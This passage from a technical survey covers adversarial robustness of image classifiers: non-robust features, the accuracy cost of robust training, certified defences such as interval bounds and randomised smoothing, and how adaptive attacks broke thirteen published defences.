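Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. They defined a feature as any number computed from an image. For labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

and it is robust if this still holds after the worst permitted change:

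average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

In the artificial problem above, the strong feature's first average is 0.90, and the attack lowers it only to 0.84. The attack lowers each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features are useful but not robust.

Ilyas and colleagues then built two kinds of training set from CIFAR-10. For the first, they used a PGD-trained network. To make a new picture labelled "cat", they started from a randomly chosen picture, perhaps of a truck, and altered it by gradient descent until the outputs of the network's last layer before the logits nearly matched those for a real cat picture. Features that this robust network did not use stayed as they were in the truck picture. Because the starting picture was random, those features were no longer correlated with the label.

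A new network trained on these pictures without adversarial examples did well on the original test images and was considerably more robust than usual. When Ilyas and colleagues made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different design from the one used to make the pictures, so the pictures were not simply carrying over the old network's weights.

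The second training set looks mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues took each picture, chose a target class at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network choose that class, and used the class as the picture's label. A picture of a cat might therefore be labelled "dog", even though only the perturbation had anything to do with dogs. A network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images with good accuracy.

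The network learned to recognise real dogs from adversarial perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of dogs. This also explains transfer, because two networks trained on similar images will probably learn many of the same patterns.

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* claims more than the paper's experiment supports. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use useful but fragile features. A network trained on them learns nothing that works on real images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes, but replied that networks will remain vulnerable as long as such features exist and nothing in training discourages their use.

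Gabriel Goh showed that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of useful, non-robust features also covers a robust feature with a useless, easily altered number added to it, even though everything useful in that feature is robust. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that their experiment rules this out as the main explanation. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless part, and a network could not learn to recognise dogs from that change.

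People may also notice these patterns more than the argument suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them.

Networks trained to resist attacks seem to use features that people recognise. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of robust networks follow edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. When attacks on robust networks were allowed to change the image much more than in training, they produced images that resembled the wrong class.

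Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, trained face-recognition networks to favour fragile features by reversing the updates that adversarial training would make. An attacker trying to reconstruct people's faces from one such network succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 84% for an ordinary network. The networks could still recognise people, but they were easier to fool. This is good evidence that features can be predictive without resembling anything a person would recognise.

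Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of the weakness to the final layer, which computes the logits as weighted sums. Wang replaced this layer with one that picks the class whose average feature vector is nearest to the image's. Without adversarial training, the modified network kept high accuracy under a small perturbation that made the standard network's accuracy collapse, but it was worse at telling similar classes apart. Wang compared the two using only one gradient attack, so the modified network may be less robust than it looks.

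### The measured cost

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what the same network would score with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied that comparison for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The last three columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Behind matched network | Behind matched network, exact matches only | Behind best ordinary model |
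|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) | 17.88 |

Comparing each robust model with a matched ordinary network comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, because the best ordinary models often have much stronger designs. But Bunzel could find a score for an ordinary network of exactly the same design for only 90 models. He used a related network for another 94 and found no match for two.

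Some of these substitutes are poor. WideResNet-70-16 has no published ordinary score, so Bunzel used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, he reports a loss of 20.21 points. That implies an ordinary score of 95.34%, the same figure he gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. By comparison, WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Bunzel seems to have used the CIFAR-10 score in the CIFAR-100 comparison, so the average loss of 17.47 points is probably too high. The exact matches show a loss of about 14 points, which is a better guide, although there are only ten of them.

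Even the exact matches are not controlled experiments, because Bunzel took the ordinary scores from published papers and model collections whose models were trained with different methods. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models at 8/255 were also trained on extra data, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy.

Losing a few points of accuracy can mean many more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with 96% accuracy misclassifies one image in 25, and losing eight points triples that to three in 25. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, but they still make more than twelve times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model, which scores 99.50%.

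### Mixing a standard and a robust model

A defender can try to recover some of this accuracy by running an ordinary network alongside a robust one. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mixed the probabilities that the two networks give each class. In its simplest form, the mixture is

(1 − α) · p_standard(x) + α · p_robust(x),

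where α is the weight given to the robust network.

It might seem that the attacker need only fool the ordinary network, which is easy. The mixture works because the robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose α is 0.6:

| Image of a cat | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | cat 99%, dog 1% | cat 40%, dog 50% | cat 64%, dog 30% | cat |
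| Attacked, robust network confident | cat 1%, dog 99% | cat 85%, dog 10% | cat 51%, dog 46% | cat |
| Attacked, robust network less confident | cat 1%, dog 99% | cat 60%, dog 35% | cat 36%, dog 61% | dog |

In the first row, the robust network is wrong but has low confidence, so the ordinary network's correct answer outweighs it. In the second, the ordinary network is completely fooled, but the robust network is confident enough to outweigh it. In the third, the attack succeeds, although the robust network alone would have given the right answer.

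The mixture classifies an image correctly, whatever the ordinary network outputs, if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α. With α at 0.6, this is a lead of about 67 percentage points. If the lead stays above that level everywhere in the ball, no attack within the ball can change the answer. Bai and colleagues also trained a third network, adapted from a detector of adversarial images, to adjust the mixture for each input.

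This is consistent with the proof by Tsipras and colleagues. In their problem, the strong feature is always +1 or −1, with no indication of when it is wrong, so a mixture would have no information to use. Robust networks trained on photographs do give some indication of when they are wrong.

On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was ten percentage points higher than that of any model then on the RobustBench list for that dataset, and only one of those models was more robust. Bai and colleagues also tested it with an adaptive attack, which matters because the attacker has three networks to exploit.

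MixedNUTS, a later method by Yatong Bai and others, needs no additional training. It transforms the robust network's logits before mixing, to increase the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. As a simplified example, doubling the logits would increase the robust network's lead for cat in the table's second row from 75 to 97 points, but its mistaken lead for dog in the first row only from 10 to 21.

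RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Of the robust models at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison, it comes closest to the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy, but is still about 4.3 points behind. The most robust model there has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so MixedNUTS is about 1.6 points more accurate on clean images and 5.6 points less robust. It also has to run two networks on every image.

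## Proven robustness, 2018 onwards

A proof of robustness covers every permitted perturbation of an image, so no later attack can overturn it. But an attempted proof can fail even when the classifier is robust on that image, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

For one small network, the proven lower bound on accuracy under attack is close to the upper bound found by testing. RobustBench lists this five-layer network from 2020 with 32.24% provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only about 40 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor misclassified under AutoAttack, so no future attack can lower the accuracy by more than about 0.4 percentage points. But the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is about the accuracy that the wide residual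 network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method achieves under attack.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to obtain such a proof. It works out the range of values that each unit of the network can take, layer by layer. Suppose an image has two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. A small layer computes

h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂,

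and the cat logit minus the dog logit is h₁ + h₂ − 0.9. To find the lowest possible value of a unit, IBP takes the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative one.

| Quantity | Unaltered image | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

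Most networks also apply a ReLU to each unit, which replaces negative values with zero. IBP applies it to both ends of the range, which changes nothing here because all the ends are positive.

IBP's lower bound on the difference is −0.1, so it cannot rule out the answer "dog", even though the image is robust. The true difference is 2x₁ − 0.9, which never falls below 0.1. IBP's bound is too low because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The lowest h₁ requires x₂ to be 0.4, the lowest h₂ requires it to be 0.2, and no image satisfies both. With a budget of 0.05, the bound would be +0.1 and the proof would succeed. These errors build up with depth, so IBP usually proves nothing about a deep network unless the network was trained to be verified this way.

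### Tighter bounds and complete verifiers

For each unit, a linear relaxation keeps a formula in terms of the pixel values instead of two numbers. In the example, x₂ cancels out when the formulas for h₁ and h₂ are added, which gives the correct minimum of 0.1. ReLUs make this harder because if a unit's input could be either negative or positive, its output has a kink at zero, which the relaxation has to enclose between straight lines. The enclosed area includes values that the unit can never produce, so the bound is again too pessimistic, though less so than with IBP.

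Complete verifiers remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into two cases at an undecided unit. In one case the unit's input is negative and its output is zero, and in the other the ReLU has no effect, so the unit is linear in both. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units could produce more than a billion. Modern verifiers use relaxations to settle many cases at once, which helps a great deal in practice but doesn't remove the exponential worst case. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had shown an exact method working on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that even those networks needed training that limited what they could learn.

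Verifiers are software too, and can have bugs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that SoundnessBench, a benchmark for testing verifiers, revealed bugs in three established ones.

### Training a network for proof

PGD training does not make a network easy to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma trained a seven-layer network with PGD on CIFAR-10 that kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). When they ran a leading complete verifier on the first ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds, it could not prove the network robust on any of them. The true robust accuracy of such a network could be almost anything up to 42%.

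Certified training uses the bounds as a loss. It computes the worst logits that IBP allows and applies cross-entropy to them, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. Networks trained on tighter relaxations consistently do worse than those trained with IBP, even though IBP's bounds are looser. Melis and colleagues cite Nikola Jovanović and others, who attribute this to tighter relaxations making the loss less continuous and so harder to optimise.

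The best recent methods mix the two bounds:

(1 − α) · loss under PGD + α · IBP loss.

Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD term with a form of distillation. An adversarially trained teacher supplies its probabilities for the clean image, and the student learns to match them on the attacked image. On Tiny-ImageNet they tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the IBP term was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

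These are their results for teachers and students of the same design:

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Teacher: clean | Teacher: AutoAttack | Student: clean | Student: AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
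| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST, the student's lower bound is higher than the teacher's upper bound, so the student is certainly more robust on these images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certification lowers the student's clean accuracy by almost 20 points.

The improvement over earlier certified training is small. Melis and colleagues report that their method, AD-CERT, gains up to 5.40 points over CC-DIST, a rival distillation method. However, they measured this against their own run of CC-DIST, which reached 59.80% at 2/255. The designer of CC-DIST had reported 64.60%, and against that figure the gain is about half a point. At 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in their comparison, 40.39%. Its special architecture limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The best accuracy under attack at that budget is over 73%,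 far above any certified accuracy in the comparison.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing scales to large networks because it uses only the network's outputs. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each copy, and takes the class with the most votes. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used this method to build the first certified classifier for ImageNet, and Cohen and colleagues then worked out exactly how much robustness the vote guarantees.

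Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the top class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. In practice the defender assumes the worst, that all the other votes go to one class, and the formula becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

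Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. An attacker who perturbs the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount, which is small compared with their spread. Cohen and colleagues found that, of all base classifiers that give 90% "cat" before the shift, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the perturbation. This classifier still gives "cat" 75% of the votes after a perturbation of length 0.3, and 50% at 0.64. Just beyond that distance its majority vote changes, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

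A radius of 0.64 exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5 but falls well short of the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Changing each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs by e produces a perturbation of L2 length e · √3,072, or about 55e, so the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.64/55, or roughly 3/255, per input. For the guarantee to cover 8/255, the base classifier would have to answer "cat" on more than 99.97% of the noisy copies. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the same radius covers a change of less than half of one 8-bit step in each.

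### How certain the certificate is

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the most likely class and a further 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for p_A with 99.9% confidence. If the classifier labels 90,000 of those copies "cat", the limit is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were exactly 0.9. For each image, the chance that the stated radius is too large is at most 0.1%, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates might be expected to be wrong.

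Sampling also limits the radius the defender can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p_A stays slightly below 1, so the radius can be at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 with σ = 0.25. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a network with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 was 12%.

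Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

### Denoised smoothing

The base classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise, which ordinary networks do badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Hadi Salman and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, a method called denoised smoothing. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as the base classifier.

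Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) noticed in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that diffusion models are excellent denoisers. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps, and it is trained on every noise level along the way. At each level, the model's input is a picture scaled by √a plus noise scaled by √(1 − a). The defender finds the level at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √a, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to the classifier.

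Running the denoiser once works better than running the usual sequence of steps. The full sequence gives sharper pictures, but it adds fresh noise at each step and fills in details that were not in the original, sometimes turning the object into something else. A later type of sampler that adds no noise had higher clean accuracy than a single pass in one test, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

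Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model and classifier to certify 71.1% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. On CIFAR-10, they certified 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. That classifier had also been trained on a much larger set of images, but a network trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned in the same way reached 76.7% and 63.8%, so most of the result does not depend on the extra data. The advantage disappears at large radii, where the noise is so heavy that even a single denoising pass can add content from the wrong class.

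Other defences clean images with diffusion models but take no certified vote, and none of these guarantees applies to them.

### The best certificates of 2025 and 2026

Denoising 100,000 copies of every picture takes a lot of computation. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to represent a picture the same way at different noise levels, so it needs no separate denoiser. Using 100,000 copies, their largest model certifies an ImageNet picture in 1 minute 41 seconds. In their tests, the 2022 method took almost four minutes with 10,000.

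| Dataset and L2 radius | Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) | Lei and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 79.3% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 65.5% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 35.5% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.1% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54.3% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 29.5% | 32.6% |

Lei and colleagues say they beat the 2022 method at every radius, but they re-ran it with a weaker classifier, which lowered its ImageNet result at radius 0.5 to 61.0%. Their method beats the original figures only at larger radii. They also certified only 500 images per dataset, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

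A single noise level cannot suit both small and large radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level vary from image to image. An attacker might then change the image to make the defence pick a different level, so a second smoothed classifier, with its own certified radius, chooses the level. The final certificate uses the smaller of the two radii. At a radius of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, Sun, Mao and Vechev report a relative improvement of 20% over earlier methods of this kind, with about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

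Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace some of the lost accuracy to the denoiser, which misestimates the noise and so produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They search for the noise that causes the most damage and train the classifier on the resulting images, which amounts to using adversarial training to improve provable robustness. They claim the best L2 results so far on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

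A claim to the best certified accuracy depends on which methods are compared. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports the highest certified accuracy among the methods it compares, with 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had already reached 48.7% and 38.1% at the same radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method has lower certified accuracy on ImageNet than methods based on diffusion models but runs 9 to 12 times faster.

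### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same inside the ball, but not that the answer is correct. In a test, researchers count only the images whose certified answer matches the label, but a classifier in use has no labels to check against. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the size of the ball around the adversarial image that is certified for the wrong class. An attacker who exceeds the budget may therefore end up with a misclassified image that has a valid certificate. An L2 or L∞ certificate also doesn't normally cover rotations, stickers or other changes outside the ball.

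With smoothing, the guarantee applies to the vote, not the base classifier, so an engineer who runs the network once to save time loses it. Even with the vote, a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave the correct class with barely more than half the votes. The correct class would still win a vote over infinitely many copies, but Cohen and colleagues warn that with the limited number used in practice, the attacker can often force the classifier to give no answer.

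## Rules for evaluating a defence, 2019–2020

Few defences come with a proof of robustness. Designers of the others can only report that their own attacks failed, and readers have to trust that those attacks were strong. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, published advice on such tests that he had first given in a conference talk. In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a much longer guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Its nine authors included people who had broken defences as well as people who had designed them, such as Nicolas Papernot and Aleksander Mądry.

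### The 2019 procedure

The designer of a defence first states the threat model, and later attacks have to stay within it. If the designer claims robustness to perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 1.5, an attack that needs a larger perturbation may show that the defence is of limited use, but it does not refute the claim.

A threat model may let the defender keep something secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key. Carlini and colleagues accept this only if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the classifier. Random numbers drawn anew for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the outputs does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Under this rule, designers cannot count the secrecy of their method as robustness.

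The designer should then publish the code and trained weights so that other people can find mistakes and don't end up attacking a faulty copy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. The weights should be the ones that produced the published figures, unlike those released for adversarial logit pairing.

Carlini and colleagues call the adaptive attack the most important part of any defence paper. In this attack, someone who knows exactly how the finished defence works looks for ways to defeat it and tries them. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not a substitute, because their inventors tuned those settings on other networks. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a test set. If the designer changes the defence afterwards, the new version needs a new attack.

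Carlini and Wagner included attackers who knew nothing of the defence in their 2017 study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against them. They later regretted not making this clear, and asked other researchers to stop citing the study as a reason to test against such attackers. Researchers who design a new attack should check that it breaks a defence already known to be weak, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

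An attack that stops too early makes any network look robust. The designer should therefore plot the attack's success against the number of steps and continue until the curve is flat. A quick check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so the threat model cannot limit the attacker to a small number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least ten random starting points.

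Plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget can reveal that a defence has merely obstructed the attack. The curve should continue until accuracy reaches zero. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and a higher measured accuracy means the attack is broken.

Gradient-free attacks test whether a defence's gradients are misleading. Some estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and comparing the classifier's scores, while the Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class and moves the image along the edge of the region where the answer is wrong. Transfer attacks serve the same purpose, and work best when the adversarial images are made on a network as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network with the defence removed. If either kind succeeds on images where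 the white-box attack failed, the designer should study those images to find out why. Gradient-free attacks do badly against randomised defences, so their failure there is weak evidence of robustness.

Finally, the designer should report the worst result for each image over all the attacks, because weak attacks would make the defence look more robust in an average. DEEPSEC, a benchmark that combined many attacks and defences, reported such averages, which Croce and colleagues list among its shortcomings.

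Carlini and colleagues warned that their checklist was "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could probably satisfy every item, while Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the most robust then known, did not satisfy them all. They thought outsiders should keep re-testing defences even if every designer followed the checklist's advice. By their count, ten papers proposed new defences for every one that re-evaluated earlier defences.

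### An invented example

Suppose an engineer puts a filter in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The filter moves each pixel value almost all the way to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels. It does this with a steep but smooth curve, so the whole defence has a gradient. She tests it on 1,000 images, with a budget of 8/255 except where the table gives another:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
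| Unaltered images | 90% |
| Random noise, 10,000 tries per image | 84% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 62% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 61% |
| PGD, 100 steps, budget 16/255 | 57% |
| PGD, 100 steps, budget 128/255 | 34% |
| Transfer from the same network without the filter | 25% |
| Gradient-free attack | 19% |
| Worst result for each image at 8/255 | 14% |

The 62% should worry her because it is higher than PGD adversarial training achieved in 2019, and her network has had no adversarial training. Doubling the number of steps hardly changes it, but this only means that PGD has stopped making progress. The 34% at 128/255 cannot be right, because an attacker could make every picture grey at that size, and a classifier that gives the same answer to all of them is right for a tenth of the images. The transfer and gradient-free attacks also do far better than PGD, although they use less information.

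This happens because the curve is almost level between its jumps, so the computer rounds most of the gradient to zero and PGD changes only the few pixel values that happen to lie near a jump. She switches to BPDA, which skips the filter only on the backward pass. Accuracy falls to 3% with 100 steps, stays there with 200, and reaches 2% with ten starting points. The gradient-free attack no longer breaks any image that PGD misses. She should report 2% accuracy. The filter adds almost no robustness, since the network scores 0% without it.

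### Thirteen defences

By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the defences had improved as well. They chose thirteen from three leading machine learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Most of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all the defences. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

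Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, and they broke all thirteen, each of which expert reviewers had accepted. They had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. The attacks used no new techniques, and the designers could have found them with tools they already had.

### k-winners-take-all

Chang Xiao and colleagues set out to make the gradient useless. They replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, a tenth of them in the strongest version, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the network's answer change abruptly. After adding adversarial training, they reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

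Xiao and colleagues ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. For a black-box test, they transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, and they called this the strongest black-box attack. They did not try any black-box attack that queried the defended network itself. Transfer attacks are often weak because separately trained networks can differ greatly inside.

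Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They plotted the loss near some test images and found level stretches separated by jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient at one point describes only the stretch containing that point.

The final attack estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each of 100 steps. A wider average helps for the same reason that a staircase is flat almost everywhere but still rises from one end to the other. The attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. An adversarially trained network of the same design without the new function keeps more than 40%, so the function had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training provides.

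### Ensemble diversity

Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained several small residual networks together and rewarded them for differing from one another in the probabilities they gave to the wrong classes. They expected a perturbation that fooled one network to be less likely to fool the others. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget.

Nothing in this training should make the gradient unreliable, and Pang and colleagues had tested the ensemble with many attacks. But three of these were close variants of PGD, and all three took only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. A pixel that starts at its clean value can therefore reach the edge of the budget only if it moves in the same direction at every step.

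Two of the published results were odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4% and a leading adversarially trained network 27.8%, although the ensemble had never seen an adversarial example in training. PGD also did worse than the variant that starts from the clean image, which is otherwise the same attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had not converged and strengthened them one change at a time:

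| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with the designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

A different attack, by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, starts from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the original image.

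Doubling the number of attack steps would have exposed the designers' mistake, but it would not have shown that the defence's robust accuracy was zero. After 250 steps, 10% of images still seemed robust, and further steps did not change that figure, but all of those images turned out to be vulnerable. An attack can converge without finding the worst perturbation, so the guidance also recommends trying new starting points and different kinds of attack.

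Durgule (2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*) warns against judging robustness by how an attack's loss rises and levels off. Durgule trained two small networks on pictures of clothing with 20-step PGD, one at a budget of 0.1 and one at 0.2. Their average loss curves under attack were similar, but their accuracy under attack at 0.2 was 8.35% and 68.24% respectively. This is weak evidence for the warning, because the curves came from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks had nearly the same accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%).

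### Adversarially trained detectors

Xuwang Yin and colleagues had done almost everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected Yin's defence to hold. It has ten detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The dog detector, for example, is trained to give high scores to real dogs and low scores to all other pictures, including those altered to fool it. In one version, an ordinary network chooses the class, and the defence rejects the image if that class's detector gives it a low score.

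Yin and colleagues wrote a two-stage adaptive attack. The first stage makes the ordinary network choose a wrong class, and the second raises the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the network now labels a picture of a cat "dog", the attacker has to raise the dog detector's score, but the second stage may raise the frog detector's score instead. The loss then improves, but the defence still rejects the picture.

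Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent when even its highest possible value may not correspond to a successful attack. Running the attack for more steps cannot fix this. A poor gradient is a different problem, which prevents an attack from maximising a loss that may be sound.

The attack fixed its target class in advance and ran once for each of the nine wrong classes. It first changed the image until the network assigned it to the target class by a small margin, then raised the score of that class's detector. Each run took 100 steps, and the attack kept the best of the nine results. With the threshold set so that the defence wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

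A second version has no ordinary network and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. A similar attack cut its robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than PGD training achieves alone. Increasing the attack to 200 steps and ten starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues thought much stronger attacks were unlikely because the defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking.

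### Simple losses and whole systems

Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks than the defences' own designers had. They started with plain gradient descent on one suitable loss and added to it only when it failed, because a simple attack that fails is easier to diagnose. The designers of one detector had instead used a loss that summed four separate terms, and a search was unlikely to satisfy all four at once.

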